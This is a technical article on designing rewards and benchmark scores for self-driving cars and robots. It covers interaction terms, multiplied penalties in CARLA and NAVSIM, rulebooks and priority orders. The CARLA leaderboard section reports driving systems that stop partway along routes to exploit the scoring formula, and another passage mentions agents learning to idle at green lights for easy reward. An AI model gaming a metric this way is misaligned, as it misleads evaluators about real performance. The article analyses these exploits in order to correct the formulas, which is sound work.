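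To calculate an applicant's score, start with the lowest mark, which the applicant has reached in every module, and give it full weight. Then go up to the next mark, and multiply the increase by the weight of the set of modules in which the applicant did at least that well. Repeat this up to the highest mark. The second applicant has 90, 50 and 80. All three marks are at least 50, modules 1 and 3 both reach 80, and only module 1 reaches 90, so the score is

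50 × 1 + 30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.3 = 65

| Applicant | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Plain average | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 70 | 30 | 56.7 | 70 |
| Second | 90 | 50 | 80 | 73.3 | 65 |
| Third | 50 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| Fourth | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

The first applicant ranks last by plain average and first by Choquet integral. No weighted average would rank this applicant first, because beating the second applicant requires module 2 to have more weight than module 1, and beating the third requires the opposite.

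The full version needs a weight for every set of criteria, so the number of weights grows as fast as the list of interaction terms. *BACQ* (2024), a project that compares quantum computers, uses a version limited to pairs. It sums three kinds of weighted terms: each score, the minimum of two scores that both need to be high, and the maximum of two scores when one high score is enough.

A designer who uses this method for penalties faces two restrictions. First, all the hazards must be on a common scale, because the calculation compares them directly. Grabisch and colleagues set the scale by asking, for each criterion, which level is neutral and which is fully satisfactory. Second, adding a hazard can never lower the penalty, so an exception has to be written as a missing permission. For example, "not A, unless B" becomes a penalty for A together with the absence of B. The either-but-not-both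 rule does not fit, because its penalty rises when one condition holds and falls when the second is added.

### Interaction terms in driving rewards

Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, trained a simulated car with a reward that includes terms for several combinations of conditions. One term penalizes pressing the throttle and the brake at the same time. It is 1 when both pedals are past set thresholds and 0 otherwise, and it has a coefficient of 0.30 within a group of terms for smooth driving. In the last stage of training, that group has a weight of 0.30, so pressing both pedals reduces the reward by 0.09 per step, while the reward for progress is at most 0.75 per step. Another term penalizes steering hard at high speed.

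The reward also penalises a car for idling once it has stayed below 0.6 m/s for more than 1.25 seconds. The penalty grows to its maximum over the next four seconds, but it does not apply while the car is waiting at a red light within a 20-metre stop zone. With only separate terms, a designer would have to choose between penalising cars that wait correctly and tolerating cars that stop for no reason.

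Saleem and Kim avoided counting idling twice. Only one part of the reward penalises it, and the car receives no extra penalty if the simulator ends an episode because the car is stuck, since it has already lost reward for idling.

The trained car reached its destination in 99 of 100 trips in the town where it learned to drive, and in 68% to 98% of trips in seven other towns. Across all eight towns, it ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met. Saleem and Kim never trained a car without the interaction terms, so these results don't show how much the terms helped. The simulated towns also had no other vehicles or pedestrians, and each version of the system was trained only once.

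*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* uses a condition as a switch on two rewards. The speed reward is

0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h) × (1 if the car is heading the right way, otherwise 0)

At 40 km/h the car earns 0.05 per step in the right direction and nothing in the wrong one. The reward for distance is also zero in the wrong direction. The total is still a sum of these two terms, a penalty for leaving the lane centre, and a reward or penalty at the end of the episode. Withholding the speed and distance rewards removes the incentive to drive fast the wrong way, but the designer would need a separate penalty to make wrong-way driving worse than standing still.

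### Learning the combinations from data

Designers who do not know which combinations matter can try to learn them from examples. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules for choosing among the trajectories that a driving planner proposes. It starts from 63 conditions, such as "the car is approaching a stop sign", and 20 descriptions of what the car does, such as "the car stops". Each gets a value between −1 and 1. A positive value means true, and a value further from zero means greater confidence.

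A network then combines these statements in pairs. For each pair, it learns whether to join them with "and" or "or", whether to negate either one, and whether a statement must hold throughout the trajectory or only at some point. As in the temporal logic that engineers use for driving rules, "and" takes the minimum of two values and "or" takes the maximum. The network can mix these options during training. Afterwards, Xiong and colleagues keep the option with the largest weight for each choice and simplify the result into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the car should do this".

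Three of the learned rules are easy to read:

- The car should always stay in the drivable area.
- If the car has a safe time to collision, it should keep within the comfort limits.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it should overtake at some point.

The second rule allows hard braking in an emergency, and the third is an exception to the speed limit.

The training data come from NuPlan, a collection of real driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They contain only good driving, which a rule that accepts everything would fit perfectly. To avoid learning such a rule, Xiong and colleagues gradually tighten the limits in each rule, for example by raising a required distance from 1 m to 2 m, and favour "and" over "or". In tests on car-following scenes, removing either safeguard produced only trivial rules. With both at their chosen strengths, none of the rules were trivial.

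Xiong and colleagues compared the learned rules with an existing set of expert rules and with a neural network that scores trajectories directly. Scores run from 0 to 1 and cover safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

| Other road users | Expert rules | Neural network | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow recorded paths | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| React to the car | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

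The gain over the expert rules is small and varies between situations. Near pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the learned rules scored 0.93 against the expert rules' 0.87 when everyone followed recorded paths, but 0.87 against 0.89 when other vehicles reacted. The tests also gave the system the positions of other vehicles for the next four seconds, which a real car would have to predict. The method can combine only the conditions it is given, so it cannot learn a rule about people unless someone supplies a condition such as "a person is near".

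### Estimating a weight without dangerous cases

In scenes where drivers rarely overtake, such as when following another car, the learned rule sometimes lost its exception for speeding while overtaking and became just "keep to the speed limit". The data from these scenes contained too few such cases to support the exception.

The same difficulty affects every interaction term. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate w₁₂ for the delivery robot from records that people have labelled with penalties. If the robot never moved fast beside a person, A·B is 0 in every record, so a weight of 0, 10 or 1,000 fits the data equally well. Many estimation methods produce small weights when the evidence is unclear, so they would return 0. Losing the interaction term makes the robot too strict if the term encoded an exception, and removes the rule altogether if the rule was conjunctive.

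Adding a few dangerous cases improves the estimate of w₁₂ far more than adding safe ones. The best estimate combines the average label in each of the four situations, so its accuracy depends mostly on the situation with the fewest records.

| Records in each harmless situation | Records of "fast, person near" | Typical error in w₁₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 330 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 1.2 |

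Ten times as many safe records reduce the error by only 0.1, while a hundred records spread evenly over the four situations reduce it to 1.2. The interaction term prevents the 99 safe records from pulling the penalty for the dangerous case down to 0.83, as they did earlier, but the estimate now depends almost entirely on one label.

Records of the combination are still scarcer when the robot follows the rule. If a robot moves fast 20% of the time and has someone near it 10% of the time, and the two are unrelated, 2% of its records will show both. A robot that follows the rule will have none. In 10,000 records, an engineer would expect about 200 such cases by chance, so finding none is strong evidence that the robot avoids the combination. The engineer still can't tell from this how large the penalty should be, because any penalty above 4 would produce the same behaviour in this robot. The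 exact size matters for another robot that earns 20 for arriving sooner.

Engineers can get the missing information by creating the dangerous combination in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. They can also describe it to people and ask how bad it would be, as Braziunas and Boutilier do with hypothetical situations. For a single pair of conditions, a few such questions may be more useful than thousands of hours of safe driving. But ten conditions form 45 possible pairs, so someone still has to decide which pairs to ask about.

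## Multiplying penalties instead of adding them

Instead of subtracting points for each violation, a designer can multiply the agent's progress by a factor for each rule:

score = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each factor is 1 if the agent follows the rule and less than 1, down to 0, if it breaks the rule. A factor of 0 is a *veto*, because that one violation makes the whole score 0.

Until March 2025, the CARLA simulator's public leaderboard ranked driving agents by a score of this form. Progress was the percentage of a set route the car completed. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the score by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and each red light the car ran by 0.7. A car that finished the route but ran one red light scored 100 × 0.7 = 70.

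### How safety and progress interact

The table compares this factor with a fixed penalty of 30 points for running a red light.

| Route completed | No violation | One red light, × 0.7 | One red light, − 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 | −10 |

Multiplication removes 30% of the car's points, so the same violation takes away 30 points on a finished route and 6 on a short one. It also reduces the reward for progress after a violation, so each additional percent of the route adds 1 point for a car with a clean record, 0.7 points for a car that has run a red light, and nothing after a veto. No amount of progress can make up for a veto, whereas enough progress can always make up for a violation when penalties are added.

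A multiplied score also never falls below zero, so an agent that drives badly has no reason to stay parked. But a parked car scores 0, so a car that drives some distance and then crashes scores higher if the collision factor is above 0, and the same if the factor is 0. Knox and colleagues count it as a fault when a crash scores higher than parking.

### Why two hazards still combine independently

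Multiplication does not solve the delivery robot's problem. Suppose the robot's score has a factor a for moving fast and a factor b for having a person within 2 m. Moving fast on an empty pavement and passing someone slowly are both harmless, so a and b must each be 1. The robot then gets 1 × 1 = 1 for moving fast beside a person, which is no penalty. Vetoing that combination with a score of 0 does not help, because a × b can be 0 only if a or b is 0. The robot would then score 0 whenever it moved fast, or whenever anyone was near.

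The logarithm explains why the product has the same limits as a sum:

log(progress × p₁ × p₂) = log(progress) + log(p₁) + log(p₂)

As long as no factor is zero, multiplying penalties ranks outcomes the same way as adding their logarithms, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. So if no weighted sum can represent a ranking of situations, no product with one factor per condition can represent it either.

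In points, two hazards do interact, but in the wrong direction for a conjunctive rule. On a finished route, hitting a pedestrian costs 50 points and running a red light costs 30. A car that does both scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35, so it loses 65 points instead of 80. The interaction contrast of the penalties is 65 − 50 − 30 + 0 = −15. For any two factors p and q, the contrast on a finished route is

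−100 × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

which is never above zero. Each violation makes the next one cheaper, whereas "do not move fast while a person is close" needs a positive contrast, since the combination is worse than its parts.

Taking logarithms also turns the interaction between safety and progress into a sum. A planner that ranks plans whose outcomes are certain would therefore make the same choice whether it multiplied progress by the penalty factors or added the logarithms of all of them. The interaction matters once someone averages or adds up several scores. Suppose a car finishes one route, completes 20% of another, and runs one red light, which multiplies that route's score by 0.7. If it runs the light on the finished route, it scores 70 and 20, an average of 45. If it runs the light on the unfinished route, it scores 100 and 14, an average of 57. Subtracting 30 points instead gives an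 average of 45 in both cases.

A designer can write the robot's rule as a product by giving the combination of conditions its own factor, such as 1 − 0.8·A·B, which is 0.2 when the robot moves fast beside a person and 1 otherwise. This factor contains the same A·B term that a designer would add to a sum.

### Stopping early on the CARLA leaderboard

Multiplying over a whole route caused a different problem. Suppose a car runs one red light for every 10% of the route. After x percent, the old CARLA formula gives it a score of

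x × 0.7^(x/10)

Driving another 1% of the route reduces the infraction factor by about 3.5%. Early on, the added progress outweighs this loss. For example, going from 10% to 11% of the route increases progress by a tenth. The gain and the loss balance at about 28% of the route, where the score peaks at about 10 points. The score then falls to 2.8 by the end, so the car does best by stopping less than a third of the way along the route.

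On average, the best point to stop is after running about 2.8 red lights, whatever the length of the route. A car that runs only two on the whole route should therefore finish it. But the leaderboard's routes were long. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 12.4 km for the official validation routes, with around 100 hazardous scenarios on each. Jaeger and colleagues simulated the scores of a car that handles 84% of such scenarios correctly and faces 90 of them in a row. The car failed about 14 times per route. Because each failure multiplied its score by 0.65, it averaged 0.6 points out of 100, even though they assumed that it always reached its destination.

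Some entrants took advantage of this. *CarLLaVA* (2024) describes a driving system that stops after a set distance. It waits until the steering is almost straight, so that the car does not stop in an intersection where others could hit it. The system completed an average of 18% of each route and has the highest score, 6.9, in the leaderboard results that Zimmerlin and colleagues list. Their own entry came second. They showed that the formula encourages early stopping and proposed a change. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score on long routes for the same reason.

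In March 2025, CARLA replaced the formula. The organisers of the CARLA leaderboard explained that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their cars. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* still multiplies progress by an infraction factor, but calculates that factor as

1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of infractions of each type and c is a coefficient for how serious that type is.

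| Infraction | Old factor | New coefficient | New factor if it happens once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction costs almost the same as before, but repeated infractions cost much less. Ten red lights used to reduce the score to 2.8% of its value and now reduce it to 20%. For the car that runs one red light per 10% of the route, the scores are:

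| Route completed | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| 28% | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 2.8 | 20.0 |

If infractions occur at a steady rate, the new score rises all the way to the destination. Stopping early can still give a higher score if the hard part of the route comes last. For example, a car that stops halfway with no infractions scores 50. If it continues and hits two vehicles in the second half, it finishes with 100 / (1 + 1.4) = 41.7. The organisers' claim that early stopping will no longer work is therefore too strong, though an entrant would need to know where the hard part is.

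The new formula also brings back the weighted sum. If two cars have completed the same share of a route, their ranking depends only on the weighted sum in the denominator, where a pedestrian collision counts as much as two and a half red lights. Under the old formula, the ranking depended on a sum of logarithms, and a pedestrian collision counted as much as 1.9 red lights. Neither formula can penalise running a red light more heavily when someone is on the crossing, unless the organisers define a separate infraction for that combination.

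### Multiplying at every step

A designer can avoid the incentive to stop early by applying each factor only to the progress the car makes while breaking the rule. In CaRL, the reward that Jaeger and colleagues designed for training, each step of the simulation earns

r = (progress during this step) × p₁ × … × pₙ − T

Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in the step. The factors handle rules, such as the speed limit, that the car may break to avoid something worse. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode, so the car earns nothing more. T is an extra penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

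Suppose the factor for speeding is 0.5 and the car speeds over one tenth of the route. It earns 5 points for that tenth and 90 for the rest, a total of 95. If the factor applied to the whole route, the car would earn 50. An infraction does not reduce the reward for later driving, so the car has no reason to stop afterward. The total reward for progress is also capped at 100, which removes the unlimited easy points that taught some cars to wait at green lights.

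Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that an agent would not learn early in training to avoid driving. Ignoring the discount factor, a car that covers 2% of the route properly and then crashes earns 2 − 1 = 1, while a parked car earns 0. A careful driver still earns far more, since completing the route earns 100.

A penalty factor cannot discourage a stationary car from breaking a rule, because the car makes no progress and earns nothing either way. Jaeger and colleagues can apply a factor for several steps, so that it reduces what the car earns once it moves. For nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, they also added a constant bonus for every step. Each simulation there lasts 15 seconds even if the car arrives earlier, and without the bonus a car that had arrived would have no more progress to lose, and so no reason to keep avoiding infractions.

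Factors of 0 also cause trouble early in training. An untrained agent accelerates and brakes so roughly that it constantly breaks the comfort limits. If the comfort factor were 0, the agent would receive no reward and could not tell better driving from worse. Jaeger and colleagues therefore use factors above 0 for rules that an untrained agent cannot help breaking.

They also tested CaRL in the experiment where Roach's summed reward failed with larger updates. The results are driving scores under CARLA's old formula, averaged over five trained cars.

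| Recorded steps per update | Roach (added) | CaRL (multiplied) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

Roach's added reward did better with small updates, but CaRL's multiplied reward did much better with large ones. The two rewards differ in other ways too, so these results don't isolate the effect of multiplying. Roach's hand-written rules guide the car at every step, while CaRL rewards only distance along the route and leaves the car to discover how to drive. That guidance could explain why Roach did better with small updates, and the easy rewards for standing still in the right lane could explain its collapse with large ones. CaRL also has an advantage because it resembles the driving score used in the test. A better experiment would keep the rest of CaRL's reward the same but subtract a fixed amount for speeding instead of reducing the reward for progress.

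Large updates matter because they let many simulators collect data at once. CaRL reached a driving score of 64 after 300 million training steps with updates of 16,384 steps, compared with 31 after 10 million steps with updates of 1,024. On the same benchmark, a car that had learned by imitating a rule-based planner scored 62, and the planner itself, which had extra information about the coming scenarios, scored 73. CaRL's improvement comes from more training, and it supports multiplication only indirectly, in that Roach's reward had already failed at a much smaller update size.

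### Vetoes and averages in NAVSIM

Designers can also combine a product with a weighted average. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, did so for a benchmark that tests driving systems on recordings of real traffic. The system receives camera images and other sensor data, and plans a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark then simulates the car following that path and calculates a score between 0 and 1:

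score = collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The drivable-area factor is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. The collision factor is 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 for hitting one static object, such as a traffic cone. Progress is the distance the car covers along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could cover safely. The time-to-collision score is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision at its current speed and heading, and 0 otherwise. The comfort score is also either 1 or 0.

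| Four-second plan | Product | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full progress, safe and comfortable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full progress, but less than 0.9 s from a collision | 1 | 7/12 | 0.58 |
| Starts at rest and never moves | 1 | 7/12 | 0.58 |
| Full progress, but hits a traffic cone | 0.5 | 7/12 | 0.29 |
| Leaves the drivable area | 0 | any | 0 |

A car that leaves the road gets no credit for progress, but one that narrowly avoids a collision gets full credit. As a result, a car that drives recklessly and one that never moves can get the same score. Hitting the traffic cone head-on reduces the score twice, because the car has also come within 0.9 seconds of a collision.

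The weights in the average may matter less than the penalties that multiply it. Dauner and colleagues report that the top three of the 463 entries in their 2024 contest would have kept their places if all terms in the average had been weighted equally. The score closely follows the one nuPlan uses to rate driving in full simulations, which also multiplies a weighted average by penalties.

### The conditions inside an "at-fault collision"

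The collision factor applies only if the car is to blame. The other vehicles in NAVSIM repeat their recorded movements and cannot react, so one may hit the car from behind after it brakes sensibly. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* therefore counts only collisions with stationary objects, collisions at the front of the car, and side collisions while the car is in an intersection or across several lanes.

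Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* documents a version of the rule for Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. The software checks the following conditions in order and stops at the first that applies.

| Condition | Is the car at fault? |
|---|---|
| The car itself is stationary | no |
| The other object is stationary | yes |
| The other object is behind the car | no |
| The front bumper hits the object | yes |
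| Any other contact, at the side | only if the car is across several lanes or outside the drivable area |

A side collision counts only when combined with a bad position on the road, which makes the rule conjunctive. Being stationary is an exception that cancels the blame for any collision. The designers combined these conditions with "and", "or" and "not" before any multiplication, so the product receives only the resulting 0, 0.5 or 1. A designer could also use this result as a condition in a weighted sum. The conditions separate careless driving from bad luck, while multiplication makes the penalty depend on progress.

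### Forgiving what a human driver also did

Vetoes make exceptions more important, because a single unjustified zero makes the whole score zero. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds two more factors to the product in the NAVSIM score, one for driving on the correct side of the road and one for obeying traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average. But a driver sometimes has to enter the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle, and a veto without exceptions would punish that too.

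They solved this by comparing the car with the human who drove through the recorded scene. If the human scored 0 on a rule, the car gets 1 for that rule whatever it does. Otherwise the car keeps its own score. This is an exception of the form "not A, unless B", where B is "the human driver also broke this rule here".

If the recorded driver crosses into the oncoming lane to pass a broken-down van, a car that does the same gets no penalty. If the recorded driver instead stays behind a slow tractor, a car that overtakes loses its score. The designers did not have to list the reasons that justify crossing the line. The filter also prevents penalties caused by errors in the data, such as a wrongly drawn road edge that makes the human driver seem to leave the road.

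The filter checks whether the human broke the rule, but not why. If the human cuts a corner on the right, a car that leaves the road on the left in the same scene also goes unpunished. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving is not always safe and that the filter could hide important failures.

The exception can also depend on how badly the human broke the rule. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the scale for driving on the wrong side, based on the distance covered in the oncoming lane within one second. The result is 1 for less than 2 m, 0.5 for 2 m up to 6 m, and 0 for 6 m or more. Since the filter applies only when the human scores 0, it can forgive fast driving in the oncoming lane but not slow driving:

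| Human passes the van at | Human's result | Result for a car that does the same |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 m/s | 0 | 1 |

A car loses half its score if it copies the more cautious driver but nothing if it copies the faster one. The designers could avoid this by penalizing only violations worse than the human driver's.

The filter also needs a human driver's behavior for comparison. The extended benchmark has a second stage with artificial camera images, which show what the car would see from positions near the human's path. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter does not apply to these scenes, so a car that enters the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle gets the full penalty. An early version of the software handled the filter incorrectly. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the correction with an asterisk because they are not comparable with later ones.

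Cao and colleagues calculate the final score by multiplying the score from the original scene by a weighted average of the scores from the artificial ones. They compared this with averaging the two stages, and with multiplying only the penalties and averaging the rest. Across 83 planners, full multiplication agreed best with nuPlan's scores for complete simulations. They suggest that this is because most of the components are either 0 or 1. But the nuPlan score also multiplies penalties, so close agreement is weak evidence that multiplication measures safety better.

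Results on the extended benchmark show how much the vetoes can outweigh progress. In the original scenes, the system LTFv6 scored 84 out of 100 for progress and 87 for staying in the drivable area. Another system, SimScale, scored 70 for progress but 99 for staying in the drivable area. SimScale also left the drivable area less often in the artificial scenes, and its final score was 53, compared with 32 for LTFv6.

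## Ranking rules by priority

A veto places one rule above everything else in a score. Designers can also rank all the rules by importance, so that a rule affects the choice only when the options tie on every more important rule. They then need no weights. Such a ranking is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

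### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible version, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule has a *violation metric*, which gives every possible course of events a number that is 0 for full compliance and higher for worse violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the metric could be the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the highest excess speed.

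Censi and colleagues advise against metrics that can only be 0 or 1, because a car that has to break a rule should still break it as little as possible. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then still reduces the violation when the car can no longer avoid a collision. No outcome is completely forbidden, because sometimes every outcome is bad and the car has to choose the least bad one.

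The designer can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave their order open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly than y does. If all the rules form a single order without ties, the comparison depends only on the highest-ranked rule on which the outcomes differ. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, they are *incomparable*, and the car may choose either.

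### Four ways past an obstacle

In an example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle is in the car's lane and the planner can choose from four trajectories. A 1 marks a violation.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | second longest |
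| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest, and path length ranks lowest. Clearance from the obstacle and lane keeping rank in between, and neither has priority over the other.

Trajectory b is better than a because a is blocked, b is not, and they otherwise differ only in length. Trajectories c and d cross the line, but they are also better than a because blockage ranks above lane keeping. Trajectory c is better than d because they differ only in length and c is shorter. Trajectories b and c are incomparable because b passes too close, c crosses the line, and neither of the rules they break outranks the other. Trajectory b is shorter than c, but length ranks below both rules, so this does not make b better. Trajectories b and d are incomparable for the same reason.

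A designer who wants a definite answer can add the missing priority, which is called *priority refinement*. With lane keeping above clearance, the ranking from best to worst is b, c, d, a. With clearance above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues tried both priority orders in the planner of their test car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path stayed in the lane with the first order and crossed the line with the second.

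*Rule aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into one. Before the merger, if one outcome does better on one of these rules and worse on another, the two outcomes can't be compared unless a higher-ranked rule determines which is better. The merged metric can be a weighted sum with positive weights, such as 2r₁ + r₂, so designers can still use weighted sums inside a rulebook where they are willing to trade one violation against another. Other formulas are allowed as long as the result rises whenever either violation rises.

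*Rule augmentation* adds a new rule below all the existing ones. Censi and colleagues prove that none of the three operations reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already had. A regulator could therefore set the most important rules and let manufacturers add the rest. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups.

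### Combinations of conditions

Suppose the delivery robot has two rules, "do not move fast" and "do not come within 2 m of a person". Whether the robot is on an empty pavement or beside a person, the outcomes of moving fast and moving slowly differ only on the speed rule. A rule on which two outcomes tie doesn't affect their ranking, so the rulebook must rank them the same way in both places. The robot therefore slows down everywhere, or nowhere if the designer drops the speed rule.

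A priority order has the same preferential independence as a weighted sum. It determines which rule takes precedence when two conflict, but it cannot make a combination of two conditions a violation if each is harmless alone. The designer has to write the combination into the violation metric of a single rule, for example by multiplying the robot's excess speed by its shortfall in distance from people. If this rule ranks above "arrive quickly", the robot slows down near people and moves fast elsewhere.

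Aggregating the two separate rules cannot produce this rule. A merged metric must rise whenever either violation rises, but the product stays at 0 when nobody is near, however fast the robot goes. The formula r₁ + r₂ + r₁r₂ meets that requirement and penalises the two violations together more than the sum of their separate penalties, but it still penalises speed on an empty pavement.

Blame for collisions raises the same difficulty. Suppose a car cannot stop before hitting something in its lane, but could swerve across the centre line, where it would have more room to brake. The designer wants the car to swerve if the other lane is empty, but to stay in its lane if swerving would cause a collision that would be the car's fault.

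| Option | Impact speed | Crosses the line | At-fault impact | Impact caused by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve into an empty lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 5 m/s |
| Swerve into an oncoming car | 3 m/s | 1 | 3 m/s | 0 |

The table lists the options from best to worst. No priority order over two rules, one for impact speed and one for crossing the line, produces this ranking. Preferring the empty lane to staying requires the impact rule to rank higher, while preferring staying to the oncoming car requires the line rule to rank higher. A weighted sum with one point per m/s and three for crossing the line produces the ranking for these speeds, with penalties of 3, 5 and 6. But if staying meant an impact at 9 m/s, the same weights would make hitting the oncoming vehicle preferable to staying.

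Censi and colleagues instead split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding those that others cause. If the line rule comes below both, the ranking is right at any speed. "At-fault collision" combines two conditions, a collision and the car's fault, and the designer has to define it before the ranking can use it, as in NAVSIM.

They tested the split by giving their planner false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 m ahead, both moving towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. With one rule for all collisions, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane at a lower speed. With the split, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road.

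### Exceptions that come from conflict

Priorities handle one common kind of exception without a special metric, such as when a car may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van but not to overtake a slow tractor. The designer can rank "do not stay blocked" above "do not cross the line", and rank travel time below both. The car then crosses the line to pass the van because it would otherwise stay blocked. It does not cross to overtake the tractor, however much time that would save, because it is slowed but not blocked.

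This works because obeying the line rule behind the van would break a more important rule. Other exceptions involve no such conflict. For example, a bus may use the bus lane even when the other lanes are empty and no higher rule requires it to be there, so the designer has to write that exception into the metric by counting only non-bus vehicles.

A conflict between rules can also produce an unwanted exception. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2020) ranks clearance first, staying in lane second and reaching the goal quickly third. In one scenario, a parked car partly blocks a road with one lane in each direction. If the lane is wide enough, the best trajectory passes the car with full clearance. If it is too narrow, passing breaks one of the top two rules, so the best trajectory stops behind the car indefinitely.

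Collin and colleagues suggest making the required clearance depend on speed, which could let the car drive past slowly. Like the delivery robot's rule, this forbids driving fast while close but permits either alone. The change keeps the order of priority and puts the interaction between speed and distance inside the clearance metric.

### When weights can imitate priorities

When each rule is either kept or broken, a weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority order exactly. With three rules, penalties of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because breaking the top rule adds a penalty of 4 and breaking both of the others adds only 3. The eight possible combinations of violations get totals from 0 to 7, in order of priority.

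Each extra rule doubles the largest weight, from 16,384 for 15 rules to about 8 × 10⁵⁹ for 200 rules in a single strict order. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so with 200 rules, rounding would erase the penalty for breaking one of the lowest rules whenever the car also broke a top rule.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind in a benchmark for self-driving cars. A rule's weight is 2 raised to the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the lowest two are not ranked against each other, and the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that collides and passes too close to a vehicle on its right scores 8 + 1 = 9. The score depends on which rules the car broke, but not on how badly it broke them.

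Weights can fail to preserve a priority order when violations vary in degree. Suppose clearance ranks above delay, and the penalty is W points per metre of missing clearance and 1 point per minute of delay. A missing centimetre of clearance then adds 0.01W points, so any extra delay of more than 0.01W minutes outweighs it. No fixed W can preserve the priority order if either delays have no upper limit or clearance can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If delays never exceed 60 minutes and the sensors measure clearance in whole centimetres, any W above 6,000 works.

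A lexicographic order on continuous quantities such as clearance and travel time satisfies the independence condition but not the continuity condition in Debreu's theorem. If clearance has priority and two routes tie on it, the faster route ranks higher, but reducing that route's clearance even slightly reverses the ranking.

### A reward that preserves the ranking

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid the problem by giving the large weights only to whether a trajectory satisfies each rule. For three rules, their reward is

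R = a³s₁ + a²s₂ + as₃ + (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃)/3

Here s is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The *robustness* ρ measures by how much the trajectory satisfies the rule (positive) or breaks it (negative), on a scale from −a/2 to a/2, where a is a constant greater than 2.

Veer and colleagues set a = 2.01, which makes the three weights about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Satisfying only the top rule earns 8.12, and satisfying only the other two earns 6.05. The average robustness of two trajectories can differ by at most 2.01, which is less than the gap of 2.07, so it can't reverse their order. It only breaks ties between trajectories that satisfy the same rules. Veer and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of rules.

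This reward can rank outcomes differently from a rulebook with graded violation metrics. Suppose a car cannot avoid a crash and can either crash hard within its lane or crash gently after crossing a line. Both options break the collision rule, but only the hard crash satisfies the line rule, so this reward ranks it higher. A rulebook that measures impact speed under the collision rule would rank the gentle crash higher.

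The planner first tries 7,776 rough trajectories, each a sequence of five choices among six combinations of acceleration and steering. It then refines the one with the highest reward through small adjustments. This refinement needs a reward without sudden jumps, so Veer and colleagues replace each jump from 0 to 1 with a steep curve. As a result, the proof no longer applies exactly near the limit of a rule. With their example curve, a rule satisfied with a robustness of only 0.01 contributes about 57% of its weight.

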